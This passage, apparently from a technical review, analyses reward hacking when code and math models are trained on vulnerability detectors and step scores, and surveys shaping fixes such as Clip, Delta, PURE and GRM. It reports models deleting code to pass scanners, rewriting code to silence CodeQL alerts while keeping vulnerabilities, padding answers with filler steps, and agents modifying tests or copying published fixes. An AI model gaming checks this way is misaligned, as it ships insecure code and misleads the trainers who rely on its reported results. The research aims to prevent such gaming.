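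The 11% depends on what share of the code changes were exploitable. Here it was 68%, because most of the changes were meant to be vulnerable. The analyser missed 4.6% of the exploitable changes and flagged 18.3% of the others. At the same error rates, if only 20% of the changes had been exploitable, about 1.4% of those judged clean would have been exploitable.

However, this analyser had an unusually easy task, because it used the same list of dangerous operations that Pahwa and colleagues had used to find many of the places for hiding vulnerabilities. Off-the-shelf rules do much worse. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 working programs from six open-weight models and found with attack tests that 324 were insecure. Semgrep's official rules caught 36.7% of the insecure programs, and 59.8% of the programs they flagged were insecure. About 205 of the 689 programs they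 didn't flag were also insecure.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked by hand a small sample of programs from a model fine-tuned to write secure Python. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs in the sample.

| Detector | Insecure share of all the code | Insecure share of the clean verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pahwa and colleagues' analyser | 68% | 11% |
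| Semgrep's official rules | 36% | 30% |
| CodeQL, in Dai and colleagues' sample | 50% | 48% |

In the last two rows, a clean verdict is very weak evidence that a program is secure. CodeQL did about as badly on Java in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), detecting 7 of 81 benchmark vulnerabilities.

### What misses and false alarms do as rewards

The trained detector in SecCoderX (*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*) takes as input a program and the type of vulnerability to look for. On average over four benchmarks, 59.37% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable (its precision), and it flagged 81.20% of the vulnerable programs (its recall).

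| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SecCoderX's detector | 59.37% | 81.20% |
| R2Vul 7B, another trained detector | 56.58% | 82.36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.20% | 75.94% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.59% | 88.36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.08% | 54.79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.87% | 55.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.68% | 43.21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.20% | 10.72% |

SecCoderX's detector has the best balance of precision and recall. But if half of the programs it judged were vulnerable, then at its average precision and recall it would flag about 56% of the secure programs, and about 30% of the programs it passed would be vulnerable. It might do better on ordinary generated code, because vulnerability-detection datasets often pair a vulnerable function with a patched version that differs by only a few lines.

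The general-purpose models in the table are old, but a newer one also did poorly on a different test. Pahwa and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review changes to four applications, and half of the changes hid a vulnerability. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on clean changes) was 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When a detector's output is used as the reward, an insecure program whose flaws it misses earns the same reward as a secure one. A false alarm pushes the model towards whatever avoids the alarm, even if that makes the program worse. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found something similar in experiments where models received alerts as they wrote. When an alert contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the alert and break the program.

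A detector tends to make the same mistake every time it checks the same program. When it does, the optimum includes insecure programs that the detector always misses and excludes secure ones that it always flags. Random errors would do less damage. If SecCoderX's detector erred independently each time it checked a program, secure programs would get a clean verdict about 44% of the time and vulnerable ones about 19%. Secure code would then receive a higher reward on average and remain optimal.

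### Clean verdicts for code that doesn't work

The easiest way to remove a vulnerability is to remove the code that contains it. Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making models write more secure code. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model on secure and insecure examples, CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses tokens, and PromSec revises the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong. They looked at tasks where DeepSeek-Coder's original code worked but was insecure, and where one of these methods produced code that was judged secure but no longer worked.

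| Method | Cases | Deleted the vulnerable code | Wrote nonsense | Ignored the task | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The remaining cases had other problems, such as missing imports. In total, 143 of the 183 programs had lost the vulnerable code, and some of the nonsense outputs only repeated the word "task". PromSec deleted code most often, and it is the only one of the four methods that repeatedly checks its output against a scanner. This is what we would expect, but it could be a coincidence because the comparison includes only one such method.

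*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for PromSec on a different benchmark. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure, but 60% did not work at all, and only 13.3% passed tests for both function and security.

Functional tests in the base objective would catch most of these programs, but they would miss a working program whose vulnerability is hidden from the detector.

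A suppression comment, which tells an analyser to ignore a line, can satisfy the detector without making the code secure. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes how a single inline comment turns off every SonarQube warning on its line. Developers need such comments for false alarms, and CodeCureAgent, an automated repair tool, adds them where it classifies a warning as false. If trainers reward a clean report from an analyser that honours these comments, the model can earn the reward by adding a comment. Trainers can easily prevent this by stripping comments from the code before analysing it.

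Rewriting the code itself is harder to prevent. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) took 172 vulnerable data flows that CodeQL had detected in real JavaScript packages and asked a language model to make ordinary-looking changes that kept each vulnerability. They checked by hand that the vulnerabilities were still there. When the model could see CodeQL's alert, it silenced the alert for 26.2% of the flows within three attempts, at a cost of about $0.51 per silenced flow. It silenced none when it refactored the same functions without seeing the alert.

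### Why training makes the errors worse

CodeQL's error rate was zero on the ordinary refactorings, so testing only on those would not have shown that rewriting can cause errors. The rate rose to 26.2% because the rewriting model had information about what to avoid. Reinforcement learning gives a model similar information, since the reward goes up whenever an alert disappears.

The comparison isn't exact because Cao and colleagues told their model to keep the vulnerability, whereas a model in training can also remove the alert by fixing the flaw. The 26.2% therefore measures how often a rewrite that fools CodeQL is easy to find, not how often a model would find one in training. Using several analysers helps only partly. Of the rewrites that all three tested analysers could be expected to handle, 53% escaped all three.

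Training can also do harm without inventing any new tricks. Suppose a detector misses 4.6% of insecure programs, as in the *Peer Pressure* audit, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that training stops the model from writing anything the detector flags, and leaves the remaining programs in their original proportions. The result depends on how often the model wrote secure code in the first place:

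| Secure programs before training | Insecure programs after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 82% |

In the last row, the model begins with 1 secure program in 100, and the detector misses between 4 and 5 of the 99 insecure ones. After training, every program passes the detector, but about four in five are insecure. The same detector error rate therefore leaves the largest share of insecure programs on the tasks where the model wrote the fewest secure programs before training.

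Training may also change the original proportions. If an undetected insecure program is shorter, or scores higher on another part of the reward, training will favour it over the secure one. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, the share of vulnerable changes that got past a fixed early version of the reviewing models rose from 19% to 37% as the attacking models trained. The attacking models were rewarded for hiding vulnerabilities, so a model rewarded for clean code would probably learn to get vulnerabilities past a detector more slowly, if at all.

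Detectors can also fail when the code they judge changes, even if nobody is trying to fool them. Han and colleagues had a language model write Semgrep rules based on programs from their benchmark tasks, and these rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. When the rules were based on only half of the tasks, they caught 97.0% of the insecure programs from that half and 7.0% from the other half. Training a code model changes the programs it writes, so a detector's accuracy at the start doesn't reliably predict its accuracy later.

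### Judging unfinished code

To give token-level rewards while the model is writing, a detector has to judge unfinished code, which is harder than judging a complete program because the flaw may not exist yet. Programs A and B from the first section are identical until the third condition of the `if` statement, where A checks `i < 0` and B skips to `i >= len`. Before that point, any detector must give both the same score. Even after B omits the check, the model could still add it on the next line. The program becomes vulnerable only when it reads the array without having checked the lower bound, so any earlier verdict is a guess about what the model will write next.

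Detectors also miss more vulnerabilities when they lack context. Code fragments often don't parse, and *SymLift* (2026), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities in them, points out that even a fragment that parses can lack information an analyser needs. Han and colleagues found that Semgrep's official rules had a recall of 78.8% on complete Python programs but only 39.2% on incomplete snippets. For Java, recall fell from 24.1% to 8.5%. Checking each statement as soon as it was complete raised recall on the Python snippets to 54.4%, still well below the figure for complete programs.

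Language models also do badly on this task. Yu and colleagues asked several general-purpose models to judge partial code from SVEN one step at a time. The best model, GPT-oss-120B, had an F1 score of about 26%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Most of the model's alerts were right, but it caught only 16% of the vulnerable steps. Accuracy is misleading here because most steps are safe, and one model was 88% accurate with an F1 score of zero.

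SecCodePRM, which Yu and colleagues trained for this purpose, scored 50% on the partial code. It scored 72% on whole SVEN programs, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the second is calculated over programs instead of steps. So unfinished code contains useful evidence. Yu and colleagues also report that human experts can identify a flaw after reading about 60% of the code. But SecCodePRM's step labels come from patches and static analysers, so mistakes in those sources can carry over into its scores.

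Penalizing a model for vulnerable draft code can count against an attempt that ends in a secure program, even when the detector is right about the draft. Han and colleagues examined 70 alerts about code that models had drafted while reasoning, in cases where the final program was secure. In 45 of them, the draft was vulnerable and the model fixed it before finishing. The other 25 were false alarms. A penalty for each alert would have counted against all 70 of these successful attempts, unless a later reward cancelled it.

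### Running the program instead

The best way to address these problems is to attack the program and check whether the attack works. In the 600-change audit, a reward based on exploits would have corrected all 54 of the analyser's errors. Such a reward also seems to help in training, since Le and colleagues' larger model wrote more secure, working programs when attacks replaced the static analyser in its reward.

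The effort of checking security depends mostly on setting up the tests. Once an application is running for its functional tests, Pahwa and colleagues' security check takes only one more request. But building and running the applications, rather than GPU computation, limited how fast they could train. They also needed a working exploit for each location in the code before they could use it. In their first application, a pattern search proposed 86 locations, and they could confirm only 38.

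Coverage is a more serious limit. Each exploit tests for one type of vulnerability that trainers must choose in advance. Pahwa and colleagues' tests leave out flaws that take several steps to exploit, depend on the state of the application or build up over several changes. The 156 audited changes that had a clean verdict and no working exploit may therefore contain other vulnerabilities, so more than 11% of the changes with clean verdicts could be insecure.

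Models can also pass executed tests without solving the problem themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes coding agents that looked up the published fix for a bug and used it to write their own patch. The resulting program may well be secure, but the model has learned to look up fixes instead of writing secure code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other weaknesses that agents can exploit, including visible tests and test software that the agent can modify. An agent that changes the tests can pass with code that is still vulnerable.

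Trainers can close many of these openings by isolating the tests from the agent. Asking another model to look for cheating is less reliable. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave models records of coding sessions, about half of which contained cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several.

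## What happens when models are trained on step-by-step scores?

When trainers reward a model with the sum of its step scores, training often collapses, and the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have studied process reward models most closely. Code models also exploit step scores, but trainers have mostly limited the harm by capping how much those scores can add to the total reward.

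### One-word steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an early and detailed example in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train several models on mathematics problems, starting with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. A correct final answer earned a success reward of 5, and a process reward model gave each reasoning step a score of up to 1.

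With the success reward alone, the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the training data and fell further with later passes. The model wrote longer answers with more and shorter steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One of these answers had a return of 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps, since a correct answer adds at most 5 and each step at most 1.

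The scorer's training labels help explain why it gave empty steps high scores. Gao and colleagues had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A step that contributes nothing leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it is usually labelled correct.

The step scores also changed the optimal policy. Six useless steps scored at 0.9 each earn more than a correct answer. A padded correct answer still earns more than an equally padded wrong one, but only until the answer reaches the maximum length. If a short step takes five tokens, leaving out 100 tokens of real working makes room for twenty more steps, worth about 18 points. The best policy is then to fill the space with short steps and never solve the problem, which is roughly what the model learned to do.

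### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. *Clip* chooses a threshold η and gives a step with score r the reward

min(r − η, 0)

so a step that reaches the threshold earns nothing, and a worse one loses the shortfall. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets nothing, and the step before it keeps its whole score.

Suppose an answer has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and η is 0.7. Clip gives the steps rewards of 0, −0.1, 0 and 0, which add up to −0.1. Delta gives them 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The other scores cancel in any answer with at least two steps, so Delta's total is always the first step's score. For an answer with only one step, the total is zero.

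| Reward | Added total | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | Zero | 30.6% |
| With step scores | Sum of the scores | 11.2% |
| With Clip | Minus the sum of the shortfalls | 30.3% |
| With Delta | First step's score | 30.7% |
| With Clip, then Delta | Minus the first step's shortfall | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta both fail the constant-total test because their totals vary, but both are much safer than the plain sum. Clip's total is never above zero, so no wrong answer can beat a correct answer that has no step below the threshold. Delta's total lies between 0 and 1, so it can't make up for the 5 points that a wrong answer loses.

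Gao and colleagues also used a KL penalty with β = 0.1, but Delta still shifts the optimal policy under this penalty. If the first steps of two correct answers differ by 0.1 in score, Delta multiplies the odds in favor of the answer with the higher-scoring first step by about 2.7.

Delta can also train the model to favour a worse step, even when its added rewards have the same total either way. The update for a step counts only the rewards from that step onwards, and Delta subtracts the step's score from the previous step's reward. Gao and colleagues show in an appendix that the rewards counted therefore add up to the step's own score plus the success reward. Suppose that, in the middle of a solution, the model can choose between a step that scores 0.7 and leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and one that scores 0.98 and leads to a correct answer 78% of the time. Delta's added total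 is the same for both, so with a success reward of 5, the first is better by 0.1. However, the update compares 0.7 + 4.0 = 4.7 with 0.98 + 3.9 = 4.88 and favours the second. This can't happen with potential-based shaping, because the added rewards from a step onwards have the same sum whichever step the model chooses.

The gains over the success reward were small. Combining Clip and Delta raised accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 points for five of the six models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the sixth. The main benefit was that training no longer collapsed.

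### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, NeurIPS 2025) blame the collapse on adding up the step scores. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. PURE computes this by weighting the scores with the same formula that SecCodePRM uses to rank programs, with the temperature set to 0.1. At that setting, one vulnerable step among twenty brings the result almost down to its own score, so padding no longer helps.

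In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an answer begins with three planning steps that score 2.71 in total. Six steps of flawed working then bring the total down to 2.54, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan. When they trained a model on summed scores, it learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

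Training on the lowest score lasted much longer and worked well at first. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Lowest step score rewarded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

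In the last column, only a tenth of the problems came with a known answer. Combining the two rewards worked best for all three models, though most of the lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. Models trained with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of training on correct answers alone.

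PURE changes the objective by using the lowest step score instead of the sum, and it isn't designed to preserve the original. The lowest score also differs between answers, so it fails the constant-total test too. A model can no longer gain reward by adding steps, but it can still gain by avoiding risky ones. In the worked example, the lowest score is 0.75 for the plan alone and −0.70 for the whole answer, so stopping early is still the better choice.

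In every run that used only step scores, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell sharply. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at around training step 270. The models had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, a run with known answers also collapsed within five updates, after the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted.

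Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got the same result with a different scorer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and every answer became the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Training with a second scorer, using the score of the last step as the reward, produced long, elaborate answers with rewards above 0.8 and accuracy of at most 4%. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased these answers without changing the mathematics, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared, which suggests that this part of the gain came from style.

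Program D from the first section, which only returns −1, is the code equivalent of the empty sentence. It has no vulnerable step, so its lowest step score would be high.

### Step scores for code

Code has an advantage over mathematics here because trainers can run the program. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined unit tests with a score for each line. A program that passed all the tests received a reward of 1. To label the lines, they had the model complete each partial program up to twenty times and counted that partial program as correct if any completion passed the tests.

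The researchers found that the model could exploit these scores by writing extra lines, so they divided each line's score by the number of lines. The model could still gain by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code, so they gave comments a neutral label of zero. They also multiplied the line scores by 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and by 0.025 for programs that passed.

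Together these choices preserve the optimum, even though the total reward still varies. Line scores run from −1 to 1, so after the division a failing program earns at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975. Without the division, the same weights would give a failing program with five perfectly scored lines 1.25, but a passing program with the same line scores only 1.125.

The line scores helped a little. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems solved rose from 73.8% to 76.0% on HumanEval, from 62.4% to 63.4% on MBPP and from 27.5% to 28.5% on LiveCodeBench. The improvement came from answers longer than about 100 tokens. On shorter answers, the line scores made no difference or slightly hurt performance.

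Learned scores can still destabilise training on code. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, gave a model up to four attempts at each problem. In one experiment, they used a trained reward model to score each attempt, and training collapsed after about 190 steps. The lack of a KL penalty may have contributed, but training on test results was stable without one.

### Harm without a shift in the optimum

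A reward can also spoil training even when the programs that earn the most are correct. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a code model 1 point for following the output format, 1 for passing all the tests and up to 1 more for the quality of its reasoning, as judged by a second model. A failing program could earn at most 2 points and a passing one up to 3, so the highest-scoring programs were still ones that passed. Yet the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while performance on coding problems stagnated. The model raised its reasoning score first, probably because that was easier than solving more problems.

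Fan and colleagues fixed this by giving the reasoning score only to programs that pass the tests. The score and performance then both rose slowly. Average accuracy over several coding benchmarks reached 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for training without a reasoning score.

Even a dense reward with no errors can lead to worse results. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared a reward for passing all the tests with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Both rewards have the same optimum if some program passes every test. But the model trained on the share of tests passed did worse on three of five benchmarks. On competitive programming problems from Codeforces, for example, it solved 29.4%, compared with 31.6% for the model trained on the all-tests reward.

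They trace the problem to the number of easy tests. Suppose a task has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. A program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones scores 0.82, while one that passes 50 easy and 5 hard scores 0.50. Training therefore favours the first program, though the second makes progress on what the model can't yet do. They got better results by giving less weight to tests that resemble many others in difficulty, and by adding a separate reward for passing every test. A security reward could have the same flaw if it averaged a few attack tests with many ordinary ones.

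The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends using process scores only to supplement test results and keeping them consistent with those results.

### What carries over to security

SRCode adds up its token rewards, as Gao and colleagues' first experiment did, yet its models wrote more secure code and Quan and colleagues report no collapse. Its short training may be one reason. SRCode used about 60 GPU-hours for training and evaluation together, while Gao and colleagues used about 256 to train each of their 1.5-billion-parameter models. Short training can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues' summed scores led to collapse after only 25 steps. SRCode also updated only small add-on matrices, which may have slowed any drift.

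The size of the rewards relative to the weight β of any KL penalty probably matters too. An extra credited token in SRCode earns 0.2, which multiplies a program's odds under the optimal policy by only 1.2 when β = 1 and by about 7 when β = 0.1. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, where β was 0.1, an extra step with a score of 0.9 multiplied an answer's odds by about 8,000, so the KL penalty could do little to counter the reward.

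SRCode's weakness may also be harder for a model to find by chance. Gao and colleagues' scorer gave even the step "nothing" a score of 0.13, so almost any extra text raised the reward. SRCode's judge rewards only tokens that look like part of a secure implementation, and the model has to write some redundant checks before training can reinforce them.

But in code, the same problem may not cause a collapse like the ones in mathematics. In mathematics, the filler took the place of the solution, so accuracy fell and researchers noticed. A program full of redundant null checks still works. Program C passes every ordinary test that B passes, so a model could learn to write such code without its benchmark scores dropping.

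The closest parallel may be from video editing. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that earned process rewards for good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising but the outcome reward had begun to fall. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Inspection is useful, as null checks are, but it used up the agent's limited turns. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. On three types of task, the agent then did about as well as one trained on outcomes alone, with an average score of 0.568 against 0.559.

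Security trainers can't copy the remedies that worked in mathematics and general coding without changing them. Those remedies rely on a check that covers the whole goal, either a known answer or a full set of tests, and ordinary tests don't cover security. If trainers gave a security score only to programs that pass ordinary tests, as Fan and colleagues did with reasoning, D would get nothing, but B and C would both qualify. To exclude B and C, the tests would have to include attacks, at least one of them using a negative index. Le and colleagues' results also suggest that attacks help, since their models did much better when attacks replaced SecCodePRM in the reward.

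## How can a detector's signal be dense without moving the optimum?

A detector can reward or penalise every token without moving the optimum if training cancels those rewards by the end of the program. Every program then has the same added total, so only the outcome reward can rank secure programs above insecure ones. Some other methods let the totals differ and give weaker guarantees.

### Rewarding changes in the estimated risk

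Suppose a detector reads an unfinished program s and estimates the probability p(s) that it is vulnerable. Set the potential to

Φ(s) = −p(s)

for unfinished programs and to zero for finished ones. Without discounting, each token before the last earns the estimate before it minus the estimate after it, so a token that lowers the estimated risk earns a reward. The stop token earns the last estimate, because the potential rises from −p to zero.

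Programs A and B from the first section are identical until A checks `i < 0`. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 up to that point, then falls to 0.1 if the model writes the check, as in A, or rises to 0.9 if it reads the array without that check, as in B.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.4, 0.1, end | 0.4, 0.9, end |
| Reward when the estimate changes | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Reward at the stop token | +0.1 | +0.9 |
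| Added total | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B loses 0.5 where it goes wrong but gets it back at the stop token. The token-level rewards add up to a total that depends only on the estimate for the bare prompt, so the total is the same for A and B. The two programs still tie if the outcome reward counts only ordinary tests. If it includes an attack with a negative index, A leads by exactly the difference that test makes to the outcome reward.

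If the trainers leave the final potential in place, the stop token adds nothing and the totals become 0.3 and −0.5. Each total is 0.4 minus the detector's final estimate, which amounts to an outcome reward based on that estimate and spread across the tokens. Some trainers may want that, but the detector's mistakes then affect which program is best.

The detector can update its estimate at the end of each statement instead of after every token, and the potential can stay the same in between. This helps because detectors do badly on code fragments.

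*Length Value Model* describes the same construction with a different learned potential. Its model predicts a number between −1 and 0 that approaches 0 as the text nears its end. The paper recommends training this model first and then freezing it, because the usual guarantee doesn't apply directly if the potential changes with the policy. Freezing is the simplest solution, though Devlin and Kudenko's result allows a changing potential if the trainers record each state's potential when the policy reaches that state. The paper includes a derivation but no reinforcement learning experiments with this potential, so it provides no evidence about training.

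### Spreading a verdict over the tokens

If the detector's verdict is already the outcome reward, trainers can divide it among the tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, do this with a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. They read its score after every token and reward the change:

reward for token t = R(x, y up to t) − R(x, y up to t − 1)

The rewards add up to R(x, y) − R(x, ∅), where ∅ is an empty answer. The second term depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policies stay the same if the base objective is the reward model's score.

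Li and colleagues reach this conclusion too, but the proof in their appendix covers a slightly different case, where potential-based shaping is added to the outcome reward. RED replaces the outcome reward instead. Adding RED's token rewards to the original score would give 2R(x, y) − R(x, ∅), which counts the score twice. With a KL penalty, that would move the optimum in the same way as halving β.

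The claim about RED itself is still correct. RED equals the outcome reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the score of the unfinished text and drops to zero at the end. The last token then receives R(x, y) minus the previous score, as in RED. This also requires a discount factor of 1, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments.

On question answering, with LLaMA-7B and PPO, RED achieved an average reward-model score of 3.475, compared with 1.455 for an outcome reward alone. To test how much the division matters, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. The trained model still beat the one trained on the outcome reward. But another method, which divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, scored −0.428. A bad division can therefore give worse results than no division, even when it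 doesn't change the optimum.

None of these experiments involved code, and Li and colleagues expect that coding tasks would need specialised data. Applied to a vulnerability detector, RED would give A and B the same totals as above, 0.3 and −0.5. It preserves the detector's objective, including the detector's errors.

### Refunding any reward at the end

Some detectors produce a list of tokens instead of a probability. The simplest repair is to pay for those tokens as usual and subtract the whole amount at the stop token. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed this for exploration bonuses, which reward a learner for visiting unfamiliar states. Without discounting, the last reward is

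−(F₀ + F₁ + … + F_{N−2})

and the added total is zero. If Program C earns 4.0 for its credited tokens, its stop token loses 4.0.

The added reward can also be taken back earlier. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) develops a general version called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which allows any schedule that takes back each added reward exactly once, and never before the learner has received it.

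They tested several schedules in a small maze where the learner must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Episodes stop after 640 steps. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training for one of their three settings. For the last column, they also subtracted a running average of past bonuses from each new one.

| Reward | Bonus as it is | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
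| No bonus | 635 | |
| Bonus, never refunded | 61 | |
| Refund at the end | 636 | 52 |
| Refund after 10 steps | 38 | 37 |
| Refund after 1 step | 635 | 36 |

With the unrefunded bonus, the learner learned to reach the goal but took longer than necessary, because delay earned extra reward. Most of the refund schedules led to shorter routes, but refunding the plain bonus at the end was as bad as giving no bonus. Forbes and colleagues warned that a large final deduction can make the learner avoid ending an episode, at least temporarily. A code model that loses 4.0 for its stop token might similarly learn to delay stopping.

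### Subtracting the program's own average

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted GRM to language models that receive both step scores and a reward for a correct final answer. They subtract from each reward the average over the whole answer:

F′_t = F_t − F̄

An answer with N rewards loses N times their average, which is their sum, so the added total is zero at any length.

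Program C has 110 tokens, 20 of which earn SRCode's credit of 0.2. Subtracting the average, about 0.036, from every token's reward leaves each credited token with a gain of 0.164 and every other token with a loss of 0.036. If SRCode's penalty for vulnerable code is spread evenly across the tokens, it disappears, because it lowers the average by as much as it lowers each token's reward. Trainers who repaired SRCode this way would have to move the penalty into the outcome reward.

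One drawback of the method is that the average depends on tokens the model has not yet written. Suppose a partly written program has 40 tokens, four of them credited. The model can finish it in 20 more tokens with either a plain ending, which has two credited tokens, or a defensive ending, which has ten.

| | Plain ending | Defensive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the whole program | 1.2 | 2.8 |
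| Average per token | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Added total after subtracting the average | 0 | 0 |
| Share of that total earned in the ending | 0 | +1.07 |
| The same share with a refund at the stop token | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The defensive ending raises the average, which lowers the rewards of the 40 tokens already written. When PPO evaluates a token, it counts only the rewards from that token onwards, so it omits that loss and scores the defensive ending 1.07 higher. With a refund at the stop token, both endings earn the same reward.

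The 2024 version of GRM rules this out by requiring that no reward be taken back before the learner receives it. The 2026 version drops an earlier condition on future actions to make the method simpler and more general. Subtracting the average preserves the optimal policy, as Forbes and colleagues say, but trainers need an algorithm that credits each token with the whole program's return.

### Correcting only the harmful rewards

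A zero total preserves the optimum, but it isn't necessary when there is a single known base objective and no KL penalty. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ADOPS, a method that doesn't require a zero total. It adjusts an added reward only when that reward would make a worse action look best or stop a best action from looking best. The original method relies on learned estimates of how much base reward and added reward each action leads to.

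The motivation for ADOPS was practical. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, GRM and the refund at the end both preserved the optimum, but only ADOPS outperformed a plain exploration bonus.

The version for language models compares finished answers instead of using learned estimates. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Let M be the highest added total among the correct answers to a prompt, or zero if that total is negative. In terms of whole answers, ADOPS makes two corrections:

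- It raises a correct answer's added total to M if it is lower.
- It lowers a wrong answer's added total to just under 1 + M if it is higher.

In the earlier SRCode example, A has an added total of 1.2 and C has 3.8, and only A earns the base reward of 1. If these are the only two answers, M is 1.2, so A scores 2.2 and ADOPS lowers C from 3.8 to just under 2.2. If the padded version of A, whose added total is 4.0, is also included, M rises to 4.0. ADOPS then raises the plain A's added total to match, so both versions score 5.0 and the padding no longer earns anything extra. C keeps its 3.8.

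This guarantee has two weaknesses. First, M should cover every correct answer the model could write, but trainers can compute it only for answers they have sampled. Second, a wrong answer may end up only slightly behind the right one. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, a base lead of 1 multiplies the odds of A against C by about 22,000. In the first case above, ADOPS reduces that factor to about 1, while subtracting the average keeps the full lead.

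### Re-scoring 84,000 answers

Forbes and colleagues tested both language-model methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each answer is labeled correct or incorrect, and each line of reasoning is labeled 1 if it is good or −1 if it is poor. For each question, they added the line labels to the reward for correctness and found the answers with the highest return. They then did the same with Gao and colleagues' Delta, which subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, and with their own two methods.

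| Added reward | Wrong, highest return | Correct, not highest | Correct, highest return | Wrong, not highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.2% | 44.8% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The first two columns of figures show mismatches with the base objective. With the original scores, 30% of the answers with the highest return were wrong. Most of the correct answers also no longer had the highest return, because a correct answer with more good lines earns a higher return than one with fewer. Delta almost eliminated this second problem but put more wrong answers at the top.

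The test is harder for Delta than Gao and colleagues' training was, because their reward for a correct answer outweighed anything Delta could add. Here a correct answer earns only 1 point and the line labels go down to −1, so a wrong answer that opens with a good line gets 1, more than a correct answer that opens with a poor line, which gets 0.

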